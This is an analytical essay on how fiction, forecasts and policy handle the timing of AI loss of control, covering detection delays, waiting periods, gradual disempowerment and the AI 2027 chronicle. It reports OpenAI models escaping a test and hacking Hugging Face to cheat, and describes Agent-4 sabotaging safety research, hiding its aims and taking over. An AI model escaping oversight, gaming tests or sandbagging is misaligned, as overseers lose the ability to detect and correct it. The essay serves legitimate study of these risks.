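Because the shutdown takes ten days, the operators have to start it before day 4. Nothing dramatic happens on day 4, and with the point of no return still ten days away, they may believe they have plenty of time. Films avoid this problem by making the shutdown almost instant. A hero who only has to cut a wire or pull out a drive can decide in the final seconds, so the decision and the disaster can happen in the same scene.

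Concealment delays detection, and slow institutions delay decisions. In Yudkowsky's three-second scenario, detection comes after the point of no return, so even an immediate response would be too late.

The arithmetic also makes the problem look easier than it is. The people in the emergency don't know that day 14 is the limit. The limit may move too, as it does in *Terminator 2* when Skynet's operators try to switch it off.

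### How long people take to notice and decide

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that they were trying to cheat on the test and had guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help. The immediate damage was limited, and the models weren't trying to seize power. But the incident provides real dates to compare with those in fiction.

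According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, the first escape attempts came as early as 9 July, and the breach at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. If that week began on 9 July, OpenAI noticed about three days after the breach ended, too late to stop it.

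OpenAI could have noticed the danger sooner. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Around 1,200 agents in separate test environments eventually worked together on a message board, and around 700 took part in the attack. An internal team had seen an agent using such a board in late May, roughly six weeks before the first escape attempts, which should have been long enough to investigate. Detection in the formula therefore has to mean understanding that something is dangerous, which may happen long after somebody first sees it.

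Deciding can be slow even when the danger is obvious. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND. Players acted as senior US security officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they first needed to know who was responsible. Hugging Face was in a similar position when it reported its attack to the police. Many players also thought that a rogue AI would already have spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible, which would put the point of no return before their meeting started.

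Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs.

The table suggests that it is good to make decisions before an emergency, and several proposals would do this. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) recommends that developers announce in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for, which results will trigger a response, and what security measures will follow. Chatham House, the London policy institute, wants governments to have ready-made tools for particular kinds of crisis, because improvising everything would probably take too long. For accidental losses of control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes measures resembling electrical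 circuit breakers, which trip without a human decision.

Other measures apply after detection. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, perhaps through emergency phone lines like those for nuclear accidents. This could speed up the response, but because the clock would start only at discovery, the rule would not have helped during the week when OpenAI hadn't noticed.

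The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, would shorten the time needed to intervene. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the act would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. This is the nearest thing in current policy to the switch that film heroes run towards. It would work only on systems that the developer still controls, so it would not stop Skynet in *Terminator 3*.

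### A waiting period as a window

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The hobbits have to rouse him while an army is cutting down his forest. The comparison suggests two possible remedies, speeding up institutions or slowing down AI development.

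Amodei has since called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

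This proposal tries to create a window by delaying the point of no return, rather than by making anybody notice or decide faster. If a 14-day wait moved that point from day 14 to day 28 in the worked example, the operators would finish on day 18 with ten days to spare. This would work in reality only if the danger came from the new model's contribution to research and people used the wait to look for it.

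The wait might also delay superintelligence by less than its supporters hope. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Waiting 60 days before using each new frontier model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two whose value Amodei had written about in September. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. The result comes from a single takeoff model, but any waiting rule that lets research continue with older systems will have this weakness to some degree.

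Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is much shorter than Amodei recommended, though he said the period might grow. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. So people can use extra time, although the number alone doesn't show whether any of those issues could have led to a loss of control.

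Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait per model generation is absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, so the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had criticised Amodei for wanting to slow to about 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. He now puts Amodei's proposed speed at 85 km/h. The fog matters to his argument as much as the speed because, unlike a film hero who can see the timer and work out how fast to go, a driver who can't see the edge can't know how much slowing down is enough.

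In a related proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that companies should file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed number of days. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90 as models become more capable, because some of their problems, such as those that appear in groups of agents or over long tasks, take longer to find. The auditor could release a version early in an emergency, for example if a company needed it to counter a model that was already causing damage. Without that exception, the wait would postpone the point of no return for one danger but delay the response to another.

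Any such test also assumes that the model will reveal its faults while people are watching. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use. An AI hiding its aims would probably behave well for 90 days as easily as for 14.

### Whether warnings will come, and whether anyone will act on them

The case for expecting warnings depends mainly on gradual progress. If AI systems become dangerous by degrees, weak ones should misbehave before strong ones do, and people should catch some of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of warning signs on this basis. At level 2, odd behaviour appears only occasionally in deployed systems. By level 4 it is widespread, with measurable harm or evidence of deliberate concealment, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. People who watched closely for these signs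 could intervene before level 5. Barnett and colleagues similarly expect a long middle period in which AI is neither powerless nor unstoppable.

Fiction usually gives people one moment to intervene, as *AI 2027* does with its single decision point, but gradual AI progress could open several windows. If people had an independent 30% chance of responding well in each of three windows, their chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, though. A company that misses the first warning because nobody monitors its test systems is likely to miss the second for the same reason.

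Events in 2026 give both sides some support. Many people called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and it did less harm than a similar attack on a hospital or a power grid might have. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while", and that staff always tried to patch the holes. People can come to see escapes as manageable when small ones happen often. Detection has also depended on luck. Anthropic learned that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access when it emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

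Even a warning that everyone notices may not lead to useful action. In his 2021 exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky pointed out that Covid-19 had killed about 600,000 Americans without changing American institutions much. He expected bureaucracies to treat an AI disaster as a chance to enlarge their budgets, and thought them far less likely to do the particular thing that was needed.

The law also does little to make warnings easier to collect. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose safety incidents, but Booth reports that the rules apply only where an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act had done most of their work before the public knew about the attack. The bill appeared two days after OpenAI's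 announcement, but its draft is dated 13 July. It would require companies to report a loss of control only if it happened outside structured testing, so it might not cover a repeat of the incident its sponsors cited.

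## Losses of control too slow and diffuse to dramatize

Some disasters never produce an incident that anyone could report. Nitrates from American farms wash down the Mississippi year after year and feed a dead zone in the Gulf of Mexico larger than New Jersey, but no single day of this would lead the news. Rob Nixon, an English professor, calls such harm "slow violence". In Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*, he explains that it is hard to write about because the damage builds up over many years and in many places, which leaves a writer with no obvious event, culprit or climax. By the time people fall ill, the cause may have been forgotten, and often nobody counts the victims.

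Nixon collected examples of people who found ways to tell stories about slow harm. In *Gasland*, a documentary about water contaminated by gas drilling, householders hold a lighter to the kitchen tap and the water catches fire. *Sun Come Up* follows a Pacific islander looking for land to buy before the sea covers his people's home. The Kenyan activist Wangari Maathai compared losing topsoil to losing territory to an invading army. Each used something quicker or smaller to represent a slow process. The burning tap takes a few seconds to film, but it doesn't show how the gas got into the water.

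According to Uneven Earth's *Slow violence* (2021), the geographer Thom Davies objects that such harm is "out of sight" only to people who live elsewhere. Those who suffer it usually notice. If so, the material for a story exists, but the victims lack attention from people with the power to publish it or act on it.

Novelists have long told stories of slow decline. Thomas Mann's *Buddenbrooks* (1901) follows a merchant family through four generations, mostly in scenes of dinners, engagements, business deals and deathbeds. In Charles Dickens's *Bleak House* (1853), a lawsuit has gone on so long that nobody alive understands it, and it ends only when legal costs have used up the whole inheritance. No single villain is to blame, and Dickens tells the story through the people waiting for a judgment.

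These books are strong evidence that slow change can hold a reader. But the Buddenbrooks can see their decline in a bad investment, or in an heir who would rather play the piano than run the firm. In the slow AI scenarios, many people are getting richer for much of the time, which makes these scenarios harder to dramatize.

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes one such scenario, which he thought more likely than the stereotypical sudden attack by a malicious machine. He begins by comparing persuasion with advice. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her can't learn by trial and error in the same way, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Machine learning is a very powerful form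 of trial and error, so it improves persuasion much faster than it improves advice.

Institutions therefore give AI systems goals they can measure and hope that these stay close to what people want. As the systems become more capable, the two come apart:

| Who sets the goal | What the AI improves | How it eventually does so |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
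| Investors who want to do good | Their belief that they are having an effect | Advisers who mislead them about it |
| Police | Fewer complaints and a greater sense of security | Hiding failures and suppressing complaints |
| Legislators | The appearance of solving problems | Making problems harder for people to see |

For a while, people notice these failures and correct the measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so AI has to make them too, by trial and error against another measure. In the end, millions of automated systems pursuing their own simple goals oppose large attempts at reform.

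Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the scenario he describes, many people sense a problem and populist movements demand reform, but their demands are poorly directed. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, and educated people disagree in good faith about whether life is getting better. If there is no definite point at which people detect the problem, they can't work out how much time they have left to decide and act, unlike the characters in a deadline plot.

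The second half of *What failure looks like* gives the same world an ending much better suited to film. Some AI systems have learned to seek influence, and they stop cooperating during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. One failure then sets off others. Christiano also imagines a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the forces ignore it. That would make a good scene, but the leaders would already have lost control by then.

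### Gradual disempowerment, system by system

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming an AI that seeks influence. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend. Once AI can do a job more cheaply, a company that keeps close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. The change can begin before the AI is ready, since workers and employers have less reason to invest in skills that they expect machines to take over. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, and workers would have little reason to revolt while their pay was still rising.

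Culture has had protection from harmful ideas because ideas that ruined the communities that adopted them have tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another would remove that protection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the gradual disempowerment paper, calls this a great point.

Governments have depended on people too. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. An automated security force would remove that check, and it might also predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

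Some obvious remedies move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people then depend on a state that no longer needs them, even though winning that income would be the happy ending in a conventional plot.

Life might stay pleasant for a long time as people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, people struggle to afford land, energy and food.

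*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, and counts a loss of agency as permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it. Officials could keep all their formal powers while the number fell. The characters could therefore pass a point of no return without being able to recognise it, and the audience would miss it too unless a narrator pointed it out.

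All of this could happen within a couple of decades. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that led to its extinction. Critch placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. Novels commonly span ten or twenty years, so if Critch is right, the main difficulty for a writer is that the change happens in small pieces, everywhere at once.

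Later papers differ about which part matters most. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the entry point, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use to job losses to people being unable to afford to survive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects an intermediate stage in which people with AI assistants outcompete those without, even if the assistants distort the values expressed in the work.

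The critics doubt that the process would be so smooth or that it would necessarily be bad. Jedlička, who expects open conflict, uses a bank run to illustrate the power of expectations. Customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Jedlička calls a similar disruption, set off by the expectation of powerful AI, a "social singularity". It would give a novelist a crisis to write about, although the machines would not have caused it directly.

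Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a peaceful and gradual loss of human power might be good. His example was the aristocracy, which lost influence through the industrial revolution, a change people do not generally regret. Kulveit and colleagues use the same history as a warning, citing Beren Millidge's point that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. Fiction can support both views. In Giuseppe Tomasi di Lampedusa's *The Leopard* (1958), a Sicilian prince watches his class give way to newcomers, and readers can pity him without wishing that the old order had survived.

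### Five stories of slow change

Writers who have imagined a slow surrender to machines have mostly avoided narrating it as it happens. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) begins long after people have moved underground, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. Forster summarizes the decline: "year by year it was served with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence." The scenes concern Vashti, who is content with this life, and her son Kuno, who wants to see the surface. Forster leaves out how people came to depend on the Machine. He also has it break down, which gives the story a climax. The institutions in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario might instead keep working efficiently but stop serving people.

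Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) opens about ten years after a war in which engineers automated American factories while the workers were away fighting. Riots followed, but Vonnegut mentions them only in passing. Before the story begins, engineers also recorded a skilled machinist's movements on tape, and the tape now controls the machines that do his job. In the main plot, the factory manager Paul Proteus becomes the figurehead of a new revolt. It fails, and people are soon cheerfully repairing the machines they have just smashed. Vonnegut includes the resistance that Jedlička expects and gives people's liking for machines as a reason it fails, but he leaves out most of the decade in which they might have chosen differently.

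Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) has almost no action. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, worries about small errors in an economy that four great Machines manage. There is too much steel, and a canal in Mexico is two months behind schedule. He discusses the problem with Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, who works out that the Machines are quietly reducing the influence of people who oppose them. They do this to protect humanity, which no longer decides its own future. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

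Of these writers, Asimov comes closest to depicting a loss of control without a seizure of power or a crisis. He does this with a detective story solved through conversation. Readers learn about the change once it is complete, so the story has surprise but very little suspense. He leaves out the years in which people handed over the decisions and shows almost nothing of what the change is like for those whose careers suffer.

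Jack Williamson fits the whole process into one household in "With Folded Hands" (1947). Humanoid robots from another planet arrive in a small town with orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over the cooking, the driving and anything else that might hurt or tire someone. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, loses his business and soon can't open the doors in his own house. His daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play so much better. Each loss is small enough for a domestic scene, and most come with a real benefit.

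The change is quick because the humanoids have already taken over other worlds and need no further development. Williamson can therefore leave out the rival companies, elections and laws that would slow it. He also gives Underhill a lodger who invented the humanoids and is secretly building a weapon against them, so the story has a culprit and a last attempt at rescue.

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) explains adoption better. It starts in a burger restaurant, where software called Manna takes over from the managers and tells the staff what to do through headsets, one tiny step at a time. Other chains copy it to keep up. The systems share their records, so a worker who loses one job may be unable to get another. Robots later replace the staff, and the narrator ends up in bleak government housing for the unemployed. Starting with a single restaurant makes the competitive pressure easy to follow.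 But Brain says little about why voters put up with the result, and the narrator escapes only because two strangers offer him a place in a better society in Australia.

### Job losses as a test case

Unemployment should be the easiest part of a slow scenario to dramatize, because the victims know what happened to them and governments publish new figures every month. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research (2026) published a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. Those workers then spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut their own staff.

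| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The first wave of layoffs begins |
| April 2027 | Poor results at Mastercard mark "the point of no return" |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The US economy is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000 |
| November 2027 | Financial markets crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, and US shares are 38% below their peak |

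Citrini Research called its account a scenario, not a prediction, but it also works well as a story because it gives a diffuse economic process a dated point of no return and a crash. One of the victims is a friend of the narrators, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. The narrators name time as the villain. At the end, they remind readers that it is still February 2026 and that intervention is still possible.

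Share prices fell in the week it appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. However, worries about AI had already set off several sell-offs over the previous year, so it is hard to tell how much the scenario contributed. The trading firm Citadel Securities issued a rebuttal within days, using current economic data, according to Fortune (2026).

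The changes measured during 2026 were much less dramatic. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of US business establishments used AI, a rise of 0.4 percentage points. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year by August 2026, compared with 21% in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Only 16% used it daily. Use grew quickly, but these figures do not show people losing their jobs or their influence. In May, only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. In November, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort.

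Averages also hide large differences between workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Another 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. A novel might therefore suggest that AI had transformed work or leave it out altogether, depending on which of these workers it followed.

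Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers laid off 1.6 million people for all reasons in September 2026 alone (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). New unemployment claims averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Claims would have to rise to two and a half times that level by the following summer to match Citrini Research's figure.

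As Lichtenberg points out, the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Goldman, using its own model of the net effect, estimated the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June in the industries that AI affects. A fired product manager can be a character in a story, but these missing jobs are very poor material because the people who would have got them never saw them advertised and don't know that anything happened.

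Citrini Research may have had reasons other than pacing for choosing a crisis of about two years. Lichtenberg recalls Amodei's May 2025 prediction that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The scenario's 2028 date falls in the middle of that range, so a nonfiction forecast had already proposed a similar pace. The figures for 2026 test only the scenario's opening, because its recession and crash come in 2027. Goldman's economists expect low layoffs to last about another year before AI has a larger effect.

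Job losses from automation may not arrive smoothly. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that automation disrupts employment only a little in a healthy economy and much more in a slowdown. A writer who packs many years of automation into one crisis may therefore be fairly accurate about when workers lose their jobs. In Citrini Research's scenario, however, AI causes the recession, whereas Briggs found that a slowdown speeds up job losses from automation.

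## Future histories that cover decades or centuries

A future history is fiction written as a chronicle of coming years, decades or centuries. Like a historian, its writer can summarize ten years of slow change and explain the causes in a single paragraph. A film that jumps twenty years loses the slow change in between, but a chronicle can describe that change without dramatizing it in scenes.

Unlike most novels, a future history tells most of its story in summary, with an occasional scene as an illustration. Dated headings such as "2031" make jumps in time easy to follow. A narrator looking back from a later age can point out causes that nobody noticed at the time, which is useful when the characters fail to recognise a loss of control. The central figure can also be a company, a state or a species, so the action doesn't have to fit within one person's life.

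### Two billion years in one book

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteran human species over two billion years. Its narrator, a member of the last species, lives on Neptune and transmits the history into the mind of a writer of Stapledon's time. *Time Passages*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that Stapledon used fewer words for those two billion years than James Joyce used for a single day in *Ulysses*. If the novel has about 100,000 words, each word covers 20,000 years on average and each 250-word page covers five million. Underwood's average for a modern novel was half an hour a page, and Genette's rough upper limit was a century a page.

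Stapledon's narrative speeds up as it goes. The first three of his sixteen chapters cover only a few centuries, in which the European states destroy one another and America and China fight for control of the world. More than halfway through the book, the narrator remarks that the story has covered some forty million years, or 2% of the total, and will have to move much faster from then on. Timeline charts on coarser and coarser scales help readers keep up. The early chapters also contain most of the book's few ordinary scenes, including one on a Pacific island where two men negotiate the first world government.

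One later episode is close to a modern story about AI. The third human species, which is obsessed with redesigning living things, grows an enormous brain and houses it in a building. The brain and its successors come to rule their makers and eventually wipe out almost all of them. A film could spend two hours on this takeover, but Stapledon gives it part of one chapter, and well over a billion years of history follow.

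In a chronicle this long, hardly any character lasts long enough for readers to care what happens to them. Jóhann Jóhannsson's film of the novel, released in 2020 after his death, has no actors on screen. For about 70 minutes, Tilda Swinton reads from the last part of the book over shots of concrete monuments. So a film can present a chronicle of this length, but few filmmakers would agree to rely on narration with no actors on screen.

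### Witnesses and historians

Max Brooks brought people back into the chronicle in *World War Z* (2006), about a zombie plague. Its narrator interviewed survivors of a roughly ten-year war for a United Nations commission. The commission left their personal stories out of its report, so he publishes them himself. For example, a Chinese doctor describes one of the first patients, and an American soldier describes a disastrous battle. Each witness tells a short story with its own danger, and between stories the book skips across months of war and whole continents. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* later used a similar collection of records for a war against machines.

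The 2013 film of *World War Z* kept the zombies and the global scale but dropped the interviews and the ten-year span. It follows one investigator, played by Brad Pitt, who flies around the world looking for a way to stop the plague, apparently within a couple of weeks. This is one of the clearest examples of the pacing filter, because the same story exists in both forms.

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) covers about half a century of robot history in nine linked stories. A journalist interviews the robot psychologist Susan Calvin at the end of her career, and her memories connect the stories. Robots progress from a child's nursemaid to the Machines of the last story, "The Evitable Conflict", which manage the world economy and have quietly taken over humanity's decisions. Each story is a puzzle that somebody solves in a few hours or days, and most of the social change happens in the years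 between stories.

In *The Collapse of Western Civilization* (2014), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, a historian writing from China in 2393 tries to explain why societies that knew so much about climate change did so little about it. Slow disasters usually lack clear culprits and a clear date, but with hindsight the narrator can name the beliefs and industries responsible and date the collapse to 2093. Nobody living through the previous century could have identified the day on which it became inevitable.

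Even here, the disaster speeds up towards the end. The worst of the famine, flooding and migration falls within about twenty years, and then a lone scientist, without asking permission, releases a lichen that absorbs carbon dioxide. Oreskes and Conway, who did not need a crisis or a rescuer for a feature film's plot, may have included the crisis because they expected one. Ice sheets and food supplies can fail quickly after long strain.

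Using a future historian as the narrator also gives away much of the ending. Readers of *World War Z* know that people won, and readers of Oreskes and Conway's book learn of the collapse from its title. In Ely and colleagues' model, a known outcome creates no suspense. These writers rely instead on readers' curiosity about how the outcome came about.

### Dated scenarios about AI

AI forecasters have adopted the chronicle to make their guesses specific enough to check. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 onwards. It grew out of "What 2026 looks like", a set of year-by-year predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, before joining OpenAI. Those predictions stopped just before the part that would have been hardest to predict. He had intended to continue up to human-level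 AI and beyond, but he "chickened out", as he put it when announcing *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kokotajlo got many things wrong, but he foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips.

The blogger L Rudolf L's "A History of the Future" (2025) covers 2025 to 2040 in three parts, which end in 2027, 2030 and 2040. It describes how work, politics and culture change as AI replaces human labour, and no machine coup takes place. This makes it closer than most fiction to the slow scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues.

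None of these chronicles covers more time than an ordinary family novel. The form would allow a loss of control that takes two centuries, but the writers expected the important changes to come within a few years. Their short timescales are thus better evidence of what forecasters believed than of what a plot requires.

To write *AI 2027*, the team started in the present and worked out what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, the author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the result to make it more engaging.

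AI 2027 begins with unreliable AI assistants. The fictional company OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next, and China steals one of them in February 2027. By September, a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and secretly has aims of its own. In the ending presented as more likely, its successors gain the government's trust, build a robot economy and kill almost everyone in 2030.

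### Where the telling slows down

The table gives approximate word counts for the main text of that ending, leaving out boxes, notes and charts.

| Period | Words | Words per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 2025 | 980 | about 140 |
| 2026 | 930 | 78 |
| January to July 2027 | 2,500 | 357 |
| August 2027 | 950 | 950 |
| September 2027 | 860 | 860 |
| October 2027 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| November 2027 | 650 | 650 |
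| December 2027 | 530 | 530 |
| 2028 | 620 | 52 |
| 2029 | 450 | 38 |
| 2030 to 2035 | 350 | about 5 |

About two-thirds of the words describe 2027, and October of that year gets more words than all of 2026. October is the slowest part of the chronicle, but 250 words there still cover about a week, roughly 350 times the pace of Underwood's average novel. Almost all of the chronicle is summary. In one of its few lines of dialogue, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?"

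The story moves most slowly around the decision that separates its two endings. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when random noise is added to it. This suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage that research. Tools for inspecting Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Researchers write a memo, somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company.

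The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers want to stop, but their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. Readers choose between two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the other, it slows down, and OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI that turns out to work.

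Here people know about the danger, can still act, and disagree about what to do, which gives the writers material for a plot. No historian reveals the outcome in advance, either. The narrator looks back only at the end of December 2027, to say that this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. About 86% of the words come before that remark, although they cover only two and a half of the story's ten years.

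The pace of the story follows the human decisions, not the amount of machine activity, and it speeds up once those decisions no longer matter. In September 2027, a year of work passes every week inside the huge organisation formed by Agent-4's copies. By mid-2028, Agent-4's successor gets through a century in six months, or almost four years a week, yet the number of words per month has fallen to about a sixteenth of September's.

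The writers may also have written less about 2028 because they had less confidence in what they could say about it. They compare predicting what a superhuman AI would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Lower confidence would not explain why they covered 2026 so briefly, since they considered their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the rest. Both causes probably contributed.

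The pacing filter therefore still seems to apply to chronicles, but mainly to how they divide their words. A chronicler can cover almost any length of time, but tends to spend the most words on a period when people can influence the outcome. In *AI 2027*, humans live for about two and a half years after losing control, mostly in comfort and without realising it, and this takes little more than a tenth of the text. The killing is over within hours and takes three sentences. Both would have been hard to include in a film, so the form does allow timescales that other storytellers leave out.

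In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, one of the writers, discussed the long delay before the killing and said they had not thought much about its exact length. The AI was in no hurry and wanted to be sure it could survive without human workers, so it waited for the robot economy to grow.

Lifland also said that the team tried for some time to write a version of the more hopeful ending in which people slowed down for longer than two or three months, but could not find a believable way for governments to agree to it. A longer pause would have fitted easily into a chronicle, so pacing was again not the reason they gave it up.

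### The charge that it is a thriller

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called AI 2027 effective fiction dressed up as science. He compared it to Michael Crichton's novels and complained that it uses narrative technique where it should use argument. For example, the writers say little about how Agent-3 achieves its abilities before turning to the President's advisers, who have seen it and agree that human-level AI is near. A novelist might do this to keep the story moving, but it gives readers the reactions of invented people instead of evidence.

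Marcus also referred to the "Linda problem", devised by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. After reading a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, many people rate "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail makes the description more convincing but less likely to be true, and a dated scenario contains hundreds of such details.

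To show how quickly the odds fall, Marcus supposed that the story needed eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The probability of all eight would be 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. The result depends heavily on the 5%, which he made up for the illustration. If each step had an 80% chance, the total would be about 17%. The steps are also not independent, since a company that has automated its programming is more likely to automate the rest of its research. And AI could take over in many ways that the story doesn't describe. The calculation is a good reason to doubt the exact sequence, but it does not show that an AI takeover is nearly impossible.

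The writers accept much of this. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the main developments they thought most likely, but then had to add details that were each improbable. He thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that they had guessed the AI's goals correctly. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks concrete ones give people something to disagree with.

A writer who always chose the most likely event would also produce an unrealistic story. Lifland's example is a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so the writer always leaves it out. But the chance that it happens at least once in thirty months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland suspected that the team should have included more strange events, although each would have given critics something else to object to.

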